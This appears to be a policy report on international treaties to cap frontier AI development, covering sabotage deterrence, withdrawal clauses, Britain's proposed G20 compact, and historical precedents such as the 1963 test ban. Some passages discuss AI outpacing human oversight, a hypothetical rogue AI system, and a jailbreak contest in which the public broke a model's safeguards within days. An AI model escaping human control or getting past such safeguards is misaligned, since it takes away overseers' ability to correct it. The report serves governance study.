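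An agreement could correct some of MAIM's faults. MIRI recommends earlier red lines that others can monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can both see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Declared data centres and a numerical cap would help each side see the other's work. The threat of sabotage would then support inspections rather than replace them.

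Under the MIRI draft's article on "protective actions", any party could use cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes to stop a superintelligence project if there were credible evidence of one, normally after trying sanctions. That party would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the coalition had confirmed that the threat was over. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear-armed government whose data centre had just been bombed would have strong reasons to break that promise. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not one.

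### How long the limits last

Most of these penalties are meant to keep the limits in force, but few governments will accept limits without some idea of when the limits might end. Finke surveyed nine treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none specifies what would have to be achieved for it to end. Some expire on a fixed date, and most set out how a state may leave even if the treaty has not achieved its purpose.

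A relaxation condition would fill this gap, and Finke proposes four criteria for choosing one. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies work hard to satisfy its wording. Next comes sovereignty, because a government that changes its mind needs some acceptable way out. The parties must also be able to verify that the condition has been met, and they may have more confidence in one that has worked in an earlier treaty. Finke rates seven possibilities:

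| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unless all parties agree | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
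| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties choose later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in safety is the only highly accurate condition for loosening a treaty's limits, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could judge whether catastrophe had become unlikely, though governments might distrust its verdict. A test would be more objective, but passing it might be weak evidence of safety. In one case Finke cites, recruited testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system answer ten harmful requests, and none got it to answer all ten. After the test opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early.

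The other conditions have their own problems. A few years without incidents under weaker AI systems would not show that stronger ones were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. If the condition were a global AI project that included a particular country, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends choosing the conditions for relaxing the limits later. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed states to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. An AI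 agreement would instead start with the limits, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

Five years is a reasonable compromise between a brief pause and a halt with no end date, but companies could prepare for the deadline by stockpiling chips and planning large training runs. Cheating would also become harder to deter as the deadline approached. If the net gain of 25 is spread evenly over five years and nobody expects an extension, a state caught with one year left loses only 5. With G still at 50, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 67 to 91 percent.

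The second difficulty is that whoever prefers the default outcome has the stronger bargaining position. If the agreement ends unless everyone extends it, the government least worried about AI can demand concessions for its consent. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires both the United States and China to approve any amendment, so the more worried government could keep the limits in place against the other's wishes. Negotiators may find it easier to agree on a compromise, such as an automatic extension of one or two years while the new organisation finishes its work.

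The same question arises when the parties want to tighten a limit. A fixed compute cap becomes less effective as the compute needed for a given capability falls, so the parties may have to lower the cap long before they can safely raise it. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could use its veto over the technical body to block every reduction. If the cap instead fell each year unless both governments agreed to stop, either could keep the reductions going by refusing to agree. The draft also provides for a conference of all parties every three years, which may be too slow if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year.

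### Leaving the agreement

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also governs withdrawal. Under Article 54, a state may leave as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 rules it out unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Since people are already discussing that possibility, a government would struggle to call it unforeseen. If negotiators want it to justify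 withdrawal, they should say so in the agreement.

Many arms control treaties let a state leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. In 2002 the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, and cited the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile states. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a stricter rule, under which a state at war remains bound until the war ends. No nuclear power has joined that treaty, so the rule is untested on the states where it would matter most.

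Finke would include an extraordinary-events clause with four months' notice, based on how quickly a rival could build a data centre. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a much larger, one-gigawatt centre is 12 months. Members that gave notice when construction began could therefore start training again by the time the outsider was ready. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

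This reasoning assumes a cap so high that a run at the limit needs a whole frontier data centre. Under the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider could do such a run in twelve days with only a thousand H100s in an existing building. Four months' notice would then be too long for members that wanted to stay ahead. It could also be too short for the members that remained, because one that left with its data centres intact could exceed the cap within minutes of the notice expiring.

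Scher and colleagues address that danger by requiring 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make a sudden breakout much harder, but like a very harsh penalty, they might discourage the United States or China from joining, since either could lose its entire AI industry if it ever needed to leave.

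North Korea's withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows that even when a treaty has a withdrawal clause, its parties may disagree about whether a state has left. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it just before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed that the 1993 notice period had almost run out, so its withdrawal could take effect the next day. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty.

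North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions even though the country claimed to have left the NPT. The sanctions did not stop the programme. An AI agreement could avoid part of the legal dispute by stating that a suspended notice of withdrawal lapses and that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. It could also require the departing state to keep admitting inspectors until they had accounted for its chips. A government determined to leave might still refuse, and the remaining parties would then have to choose among the sanctions, shutdowns and threats of force available for any other breach.

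## Bringing in other states

If a country outside the agreement came close to overtaking its members, the members would have good reason to leave. Even a well-designed bargain between the United States and China would therefore depend on what states outside it did. The two powers could settle the terms and then invite everyone else to join. A group of willing states could also start without the United States, China or both, or a body open to every country could negotiate the text.

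### Three ways to start

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow and finished negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in less than two weeks. About a hundred states signed within months. The three governments could move this fast because governments had argued about a test ban at larger meetings for years, and because the three left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. France and China refused to join, and both tested bombs in the atmosphere for more than a decade afterwards.

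An AI deal between the United States and China could spread in the same way. Either country could block it, and so could 34 American senators if it were a treaty. Other countries would face terms they had not written. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would keep vetoes over other countries' training runs, which the French or Indian government might find hard to accept.

In October 1996 Canada, frustrated with UN talks in which any state could block a decision, invited willing governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of the following year. In December 1997, 122 of them did. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Russia's absence eventually hurt the treaty, when five members that border Russia announced in 2025 that they were leaving because of the Russian threat.

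For AI, a coalition without the leading powers would be weaker still. If the United States and China kept racing, restraint by everyone else would hardly reduce the danger. A coalition that included the United States but not China would cover most of the world's AI computing power, but American companies would have to hold back while their main rivals caught up.

A forum open to all countries leaves few of them out, but if it works by consensus, any member can block an agreement. UN members can instead adopt a treaty by majority vote, as they did with the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not bind states that don't join it.

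| Route | Who can block it | Who can undermine it from outside | Precedent for its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China deal that others join | Either government, or the US Senate | States that make or host chips, and later new developers | Test ban, 1963: under two weeks of final talks |
| Coalition without one or both | Any supplier it cannot replace | The missing power | Mine ban, 1997: 14 months |
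| Universal forum | Any member, if it needs consensus | Few outsiders, but members may refuse to sign the result | Autonomous weapons: 13 years without a text |

### The states that supply and host the chips

Most countries could stay out of an AI agreement at first without doing much harm. The exceptions are a few countries that make something every frontier developer needs or that forbidden work could move to.

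| Place | What it contributes | The danger if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Nearly all advanced AI chips | Inspectors cannot count new chips where they are made |
| Netherlands and Germany | ASML's machines, with German mirrors and lasers | Outsiders can equip their own chip factories |
| Japan | Chemicals and equipment for chip factories | The same |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory in AI chips | Outsiders can buy the memory for chips of their own |
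| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | Large data centres, some still under construction | Companies from member states can train models there |
| Britain, France, Canada | Capable developers and researchers | Research that members ban can continue there |

The supplying states have acted together before. The United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar controls within a year, under American pressure and without a treaty. These states would find it much harder to act against the United States, because the Dutch company ASML uses American parts in its machines, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military support.

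Even a complete halt in supplies would only stop the stock of chips from growing. Existing data centres would keep running until their chips wore out. The suppliers can therefore make an agreement between the United States and China much easier to verify, but they cannot replace it.

Taiwan is a special problem because it is not a member of the United Nations and China would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's reactors without recognising Taiwan as a state, under an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States. An AI inspectorate could count the chips leaving TSMC's factories under a similar arrangement.

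### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to start a wider negotiation through the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. It will hold the group's presidency in 2027. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China, together with its technical expertise, could make it an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four elements:

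- Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent checks: outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
- Benefit: developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it away from "bad actors".

A four-page letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, lies behind the plan. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes AISI's two directors as believing, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. AISI added in the letter that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", according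 to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The firmest numbers in the coverage of the letter are about hacking. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. At that rate, the tasks would become more than five times as long in the year before the G20 leaders meet in November 2027. Progress in hacking is only indirect evidence about loss of control, but it gives even a government that doubts that danger a reason to want independent checks.

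Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for that summit. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before this month's G20 meeting in Miami, and Britain has offered its testing expertise to other countries. Neither step requires a signed agreement, so both may achieve something even if the compact fails.

The compact sets no limit on training or capability. Its second and third elements resemble the incident notices and shared testing that are among the milder possible limits. Its first element could be much stricter. If developers had to prove that people could always intervene, and none could prove this for a self-improving system, the compact would in effect ban building such systems.

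### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on safeguards against loss of control of AI but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either country could block a G20 compact or sign it without being legally bound by it.

The United States is the harder country to persuade. It has asked the G20 to stay out of AI governance, and Trump has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX", although Burnham points out that Trump accepts some of the risks. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). If the compact drew on such voluntary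 promises, the administration could sign it without changing its policy.

China would find the language on human control easy to accept, since Xi uses similar words himself. Independent checks would be harder to accept, especially if the experts came from a close American ally's institute. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the promise reported from Shenzhen would work. Both sides seem most likely to sign a version of the Manchester Compact that keeps the first and last elements intact and leaves the checks to each government.

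Britain's record weakens its case. In February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, though China signed it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for such a law. A law requiring independent checks on companies in Britain, including Google DeepMind, would make the plan more credible abroad.

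Britain could still organise other medium-sized countries, which increasingly see a need to cooperate on AI, according to *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House. These countries could require AI services sold in their markets to meet AISI's standards. American and Chinese companies that wanted those customers would have to submit to the tests even if their own governments had not signed an agreement. But the requirement would not affect a model that a company used only in its home country.

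### What the United Nations has produced

The talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly a universal forum can move when powerful states object. States have discussed these weapons for 13 years under a UN convention on conventional arms. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 parties agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument, but they did not settle whether it would be binding. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" the instrument instead, as the conference president explains in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

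*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia used the consensus rule to block formal negotiations for the whole week, while the other countries kept talking informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats also named Britain among the countries that resisted binding rules, nine days before Burnham called for a line in the sand. Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

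Consensus is harder to reach among more states, even if each is unlikely to object. If each of 128 states has an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance that they all agree is only 28 percent. For the 21 members of the G20, it is 81 percent. Real objections are not independent, and a single determined opponent such as Russia matters more than the number of states.

The UN has moved faster on advice. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts report every year on AI's risks and opportunities, which governments discuss at the Dialogue. The panel cannot prescribe policies, and neither body deals with military AI. When the assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against.

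A panel without power could still make a deal more likely by changing what governments believe. In the case where the two-state model yields no deal, persuading both states that the chance of catastrophe in a race was 5 percent instead of 3 would change the width of the zone from −0.30 to 0.10. A deal would then be possible, even though each state still expected to win. But a panel may struggle to persuade the American government if that government voted against creating it.

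In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. China says the organisation would coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI, but has not proposed that it cap what developers may train. This could make it harder to win support for a limit, because a poor country that can get models and training for its people through the organisation has less reason to accept restrictions in return for them elsewhere. If China joined an agreement on limits, though, the organisation could help deliver the agreement's benefits.

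Some people want the UN to go much further. Darren Jones, a former British minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asking for a new multinational treaty on superintelligence. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes him as wanting "a safety first approach" that doesn't ban innovation. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis.

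### How the Montreal Protocol drew states in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that gave reluctant states reasons to join. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country benefits from a healthy ozone layer whether or not it joins, so a state could stay out, keep using CFCs to make cheap refrigerators, and let others bear the cost of protecting the ozone layer.

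The protocol made that choice expensive. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to stop buying the restricted chemicals from non-members, and they later stopped selling to them too. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals. A non-member that obeyed the limits could ask to be exempted from these trade rules, which made the rules harder to dismiss as protectionism.

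Suppose joining costs a state 10, and it would lose 25 in trade if the whole world market were closed to it. If members account for a share *m* of that market, it gains by joining when

25·m > 10

or once members hold more than 40 percent. If a fund pays 4 of the 10, the threshold falls to 24 percent. A ten-year delay before the state has to pay has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a cost of 10 in ten years' time is worth about 3.9 today, so the threshold falls to about 15 percent. Each new member then raises *m* for the states still outside. These numbers are invented, but the protocol had a real threshold. It entered into force only after at least eleven ratifications by parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption.

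Developing countries that used little of the chemicals received ten extra years to comply, and could increase their use in the meantime up to a limit per person. China and India still refused to join without funding. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay for the change to safer chemicals, and gave rich and poor countries equal numbers of seats on its board. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

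The protocol also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, whereas nothing replaces a more capable model. Scientists can also detect violations of the protocol by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 they noticed from air samples that somebody was making a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

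### Applying it to chips and AI services

The MIRI draft's restriction on selling AI chips to non-members works in a similar way. Members could also deny outsiders AI services and rented computing power. Once the United States and the main chip suppliers had joined, the threat would be serious for a country that imports all its chips. Like the threat to cut off chips after a breach, it would be much weaker against China. Trade restrictions would therefore work best on the states that matter less, and negotiators would have to offer terms that China would accept on their own merits.

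Smuggling and downloads would also weaken the threat. A smuggled chip works for years, whereas a banned CFC is used up or leaks away. Members also cannot withhold models that developers have already released for anyone to download.

A rule on entry into force would need more care than it did in the Montreal Protocol. If the United States has seven units of computing power for every one in China, and all other countries together have two, the United States alone has 70 percent. A threshold of two-thirds of computing power would then let the agreement take effect without China. Requiring both countries to ratify would solve this, but either could then block the agreement by delaying ratification.

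Longer deadlines are also riskier for AI than they were for CFCs. Ten extra years of CFC use did limited damage because poor countries used so little. Even one extra year without a cap on AI training would leave time for many training runs. Poorer states could safely have more time to register small clusters of chips or set up an inspection office, as long as the limit on large runs applied to them immediately. A fund could pay for registration and inspection, and for access to AI services in health and education.

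### When sharing spreads the danger

Critics object that sharing the benefits of AI can spread the capability the agreement is meant to restrain. Nuclear history supports them. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

How far the objection applies to AI depends on what the members share:

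| What members share | Can they take it back? | What a recipient could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and other finished products | Rarely necessary | Very little that the agreement forbids |
| Access to AI services | Within minutes | Misuse them, or train a smaller model on their output |
| Chips in a monitored data centre in the recipient's country | Only with its help, a remote lock or force | Expel the inspectors and train a model |
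| Model weights | Never | Copy, alter and run the model without supervision |

The objection is decisive against sharing the weights of dangerous models, but its strength against sharing chips depends on how many are shared. A state that expelled its inspectors could reach the MIRI cap in twelve days with a thousand H100s, but would need about four months with a hundred. Smaller allotments would therefore give the other states time to respond, unless several recipients pooled their chips.

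Services are safer to share because the provider keeps the weights and can watch for misuse. They could still do harm, since the hacking abilities that AISI measured would also be useful to a hostile government or a criminal gang. Providers could offer poorer states services for medicine, farming and teaching while restricting the most dangerous functions. Those states might reasonably complain that this leaves them dependent on foreign companies. They would want a guarantee against being cut off over an unrelated dispute, but that guarantee would weaken the threat of cutting them off for breaching the agreement.

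Refusing to share anything also carries a risk, because a state that cannot rent AI has more reason to build its own or buy it from a supplier outside the agreement. Nuclear exporters faced this problem after India's test, and in 1975 seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for their sales. AI exporters would need similar rules, because restrictions on American services would achieve little if a Chinese company offered equally dangerous model weights for free.

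## Judging when to negotiate

A government may refuse terms one year and accept them the next, so negotiators also have to judge when to try. A negotiating window is a limited period in which the main parties are willing and politically able to make a deal. Political scientists have two well-known theories of what opens these windows. The history of the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests includes one window that closed without a deal and another that produced an agreement.

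### Attention, proposals and political will

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied why the US government acts on some problems and ignores others. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains his view that major change needs three things at once. People must be paying attention to a problem, a workable solution must exist, and policymakers must have the motive and opportunity to adopt it.

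Most opportunities to adopt a policy pass before anyone uses them. Attention can move to a new problem within days, while a proposal may need years of revision before specialists think it would work and officials think they could afford it. People who want a policy therefore prepare it early and wait for a problem that it could solve. A shocking event helps them most if it confirms an existing worry.

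An AI agreement would need political will in both Washington and Beijing. Suppose a crisis creates that will in both capitals in one year out of ten, and a workable proposal exists half the time. A deal is then possible in one year out of twenty. Keeping a proposal ready at all times would double the odds, even if political will became no more common.

Kingdon's ideas are flexible enough to fit almost any case. Between 2000 and 2014, researchers applied them in 311 studies covering at least 65 countries. But Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars use them superficially. Hemesath (2025) adds in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that the framework neglects situations where policymakers lack basic knowledge about the problem. This gap is serious for AI because governments disagree about how large the danger is.

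### Deadlock and a way out

William Zartman, who studies how wars end, argues in *Ripeness revisited* (2007) that enemies become willing to talk only when both sides believe they are stuck in a deadlock that hurts them, and both see a way out that the other side would also accept. A catastrophe that they have just avoided, or can see coming, makes the deadlock harder to bear. A deadlock that only outsiders see does not make the parties willing to talk.

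Zartman concedes that his theory makes preventive agreements unpromising, because the pain that pushes parties to negotiate usually comes late. The AI race does not yet look like a deadlock, since each government can still hope to win. However, Zartman cites South Africa, where the two sides negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because they foresaw a catastrophe, not because of the casualties they had already suffered. Fear of future AI could likewise lead both governments to negotiate if they shared it.

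A painful deadlock may start negotiations without producing a lasting agreement. Zartman warns that a deal made only to escape a deadlock tends to collapse once one side thinks it can win after all. The deal also has to offer the parties something better than their current situation. In an AI agreement, that might be a share of the benefits.

Critics call the theory circular because analysts tend to conclude that a deadlock hurt enough only after seeing that talks began. Kingdon's theory has a similar weakness. Both are easy to apply to an existing treaty but much harder to use for forecasting. A fairer test would include failed attempts as well, and the negotiations over nuclear testing allow such a test.

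### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958. Radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a complete ban.

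They soon disagreed about inspections. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would spy. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had nevertheless agreed on most of a treaty, and left their leaders to settle the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests. Then, on 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of a deal at that month's summit in Paris disappeared.

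An observer in April 1960 would have had good reason to think a test ban was within reach. The public was worried, a text was nearly ready and the leaders were due to meet. The U-2 flight then confirmed the Soviet Union's fear that inspectors would spy. The pause in testing ended in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

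The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both more interested in a treaty. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kennedy that he would accept a few inspections a year. The table combines figures from Burr and Montford with a chronology in TIME:

| Date | Yearly inspections the United States wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered |
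|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | About 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections. The two sides still disagreed about whether to have inspections at all, although their numbers were getting closer. They had not agreed on how the inspections would work, and Khrushchev hated the idea of foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. He later wrote that the inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

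In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the United States had also proposed a narrower ban that left out underground tests and covered only tests that countries could detect from outside. Khrushchev rejected this until the late spring of 1963. He accepted the idea on 2 July, after secret letters between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy on 10 June.

When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection. The negotiators turned to the narrower ban and finished the text in ten days. The three governments signed it on 5 August, a little over nine months after the missile crisis, and the US Senate approved it 80 to 19 in September.

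The missile crisis was probably not enough by itself to produce the treaty. Kennedy wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, above all China, while the Soviet Union feared that West Germany would acquire them. The chief American negotiator thought that Khrushchev, who was quarrelling with China, also wanted to use the treaty to isolate it. Kingdon's theory fits the outcome well, because the narrower proposal had been available for four years by the time both leaders wanted it.

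The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it also made a complete ban less urgent. Kimball and Boese explain that ending the most visible tests calmed the public anger behind the negotiations. Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising extensive underground testing, which continued for three decades. Negotiators did not complete a full ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

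### When preparation takes longer than the window

If a window for negotiation lasts ten months and the means of verification take eighteen months to build, work that starts when the window opens will finish eight months after it closes. The parties can then sign only terms that they can already check.

Nobody knows beforehand how long a window will last. Suppose windows last ten months on average and are equally likely to close in any month, however long they have been open. The chance that a window is still open after *m* months is then

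e^(−m/10)

| Months of verification work left when the window opens | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| 18 | 17 percent |
| 12 | 30 percent |
| 6 | 55 percent |
| 2 | 82 percent |

The table assumes that the parties can negotiate the text while engineers finish the equipment. Doing a year of the work in advance would more than triple the chance of having an eighteen-month system ready in time.

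Inspectors could start counting AI chips quite soon if governments let them in, but secure monitoring devices might take several months to a few years. A negotiating window that opened next month would therefore favour limits on large, declared data centres. It would probably be too short for a ban on algorithm research, which, like underground nuclear testing, would be the hardest part to check.

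The parties could also sign during the window and have the limits take effect once the equipment was ready. This would save time, but a government that had changed its mind could delay installing it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* would instead save time by applying the limits immediately and leaving the conditions for loosening them until later.

### The case for acting early

Agreement may be easier while nobody knows who will win the race. Suppose two evenly matched states expect advanced AI to be worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each dislikes risk, so it values an outcome by its square root. An even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each state, the same as a certain 25. Both would therefore accept any split from 25–75 to 75–25, even if racing carried no risk of catastrophe. Once the winner is obvious, it will want the whole 100 and will no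 longer accept any of these splits.

This argument depends on governments being uncertain, but they may be overconfident. If each state thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, a race is worth 7 to each, the same as a guaranteed share of 49. Both would then accept only splits between 49–51 and 51–49.

Delay could also make an agreement impossible to enforce. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. The five include the discovery of better algorithms, which people cannot be made to forget, and the creation of a model that is itself catastrophically dangerous.

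Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the finished weights can run it on a few. The weights of the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte. A country that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which countries delete every copy of a rogue AI system and then, alarmed by the incident, agree to limit training. Unless they could verify the deletion, they would start the agreement suspecting each other of having kept the system.

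An agreement now would also have fewer parties to satisfy than one made later may have. Barnett notes that the United States and China lead in AI and could each bring in their allies. If AI development spread to more countries, or more states stopped siding with either power, more countries would have to sign. Faster progress would also leave less time to react. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and would come too late if work on them began after the most advanced systems arrived.

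Barnett, who works at MIRI, says there are no clear points of no return and that governments should therefore act before they are sure. But someone could make this argument in any year, so it does not help governments choose the right one. Governments can make better use of his evidence that chips are spreading and that methods of training across many small sites are improving, because they can measure both trends.

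### The case for waiting

Governments may know more about the danger in a year or two. Convincing evidence could create a zone of agreement where none exists today, as it did in the two-state model when both states raised their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Engineers could also improve verification, and voters who had seen AI cause harm might demand limits.

Suppose a deal has a 10 percent chance of success this year and would have a 15 percent chance next year. If governments can try only once, waiting is better unless there is more than a one-in-three chance that something irreversible happens in the meantime. Governments can usually try twice, though. Suppose a failed attempt reduces next year's chance from 15 to 12 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance of an irreversible event. Trying in both years then succeeds about 19 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for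 waiting.

A better reason to wait, suggested by the test ban, is that a weak agreement can use up the public pressure that might have produced a strong one. But negotiators had already failed for almost five years to get a complete test ban, and rejecting the narrower treaty would have meant more fallout. Settling for a partial agreement makes sense when the part left out could not be verified anyway, but less sense when another year of work would make that part verifiable.

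Much of the disagreement disappears if governments separate preparing for limits from imposing them. Barnett's own proposals are to track chips, keep their production in a few places, develop monitoring equipment, follow what models can do and share information with rivals. None of these would stop anyone from training a model, although companies would bear some of the cost and give up some secrecy.

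### Whether a smaller gap helps

Zartman says the right moment to negotiate is when "the upper hand slips and the lower hand rises". On this view, a shrinking American lead should make the United States more willing to negotiate, because it could no longer count on winning.

Gan finds that the same change can make an agreement harder to keep, because it leaves less time to respond to a secret advance. If a country has *w* months to respond, the monitoring needed to deter cheating, measured in expected discoveries per month, is

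0.383 / w

With twelve months to respond, this comes to 0.032. The two countries would pay for at most 0.056, so an agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. As computing power grows, the response time eventually falls below 6.9 months.

| Relationship between the countries | Response time at the start | Last month in which a deal could hold |
|---|---|---|
| One is six months behind and has less computing power | 12 months | 18.9 |
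| The same lag, but the follower relies more on its own research | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| The same lag, with equal computing power | 4.4 months | Never |
| Equal in everything, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12 months | 12.4 |
| Equal in everything, and a 6-month lead would be decisive | 6 months | Never |

The second row assumes that 41 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, compared with 81 percent in the first. Halving the cost of monitoring would make it possible for countries with equal computing power to reach an agreement at the start.

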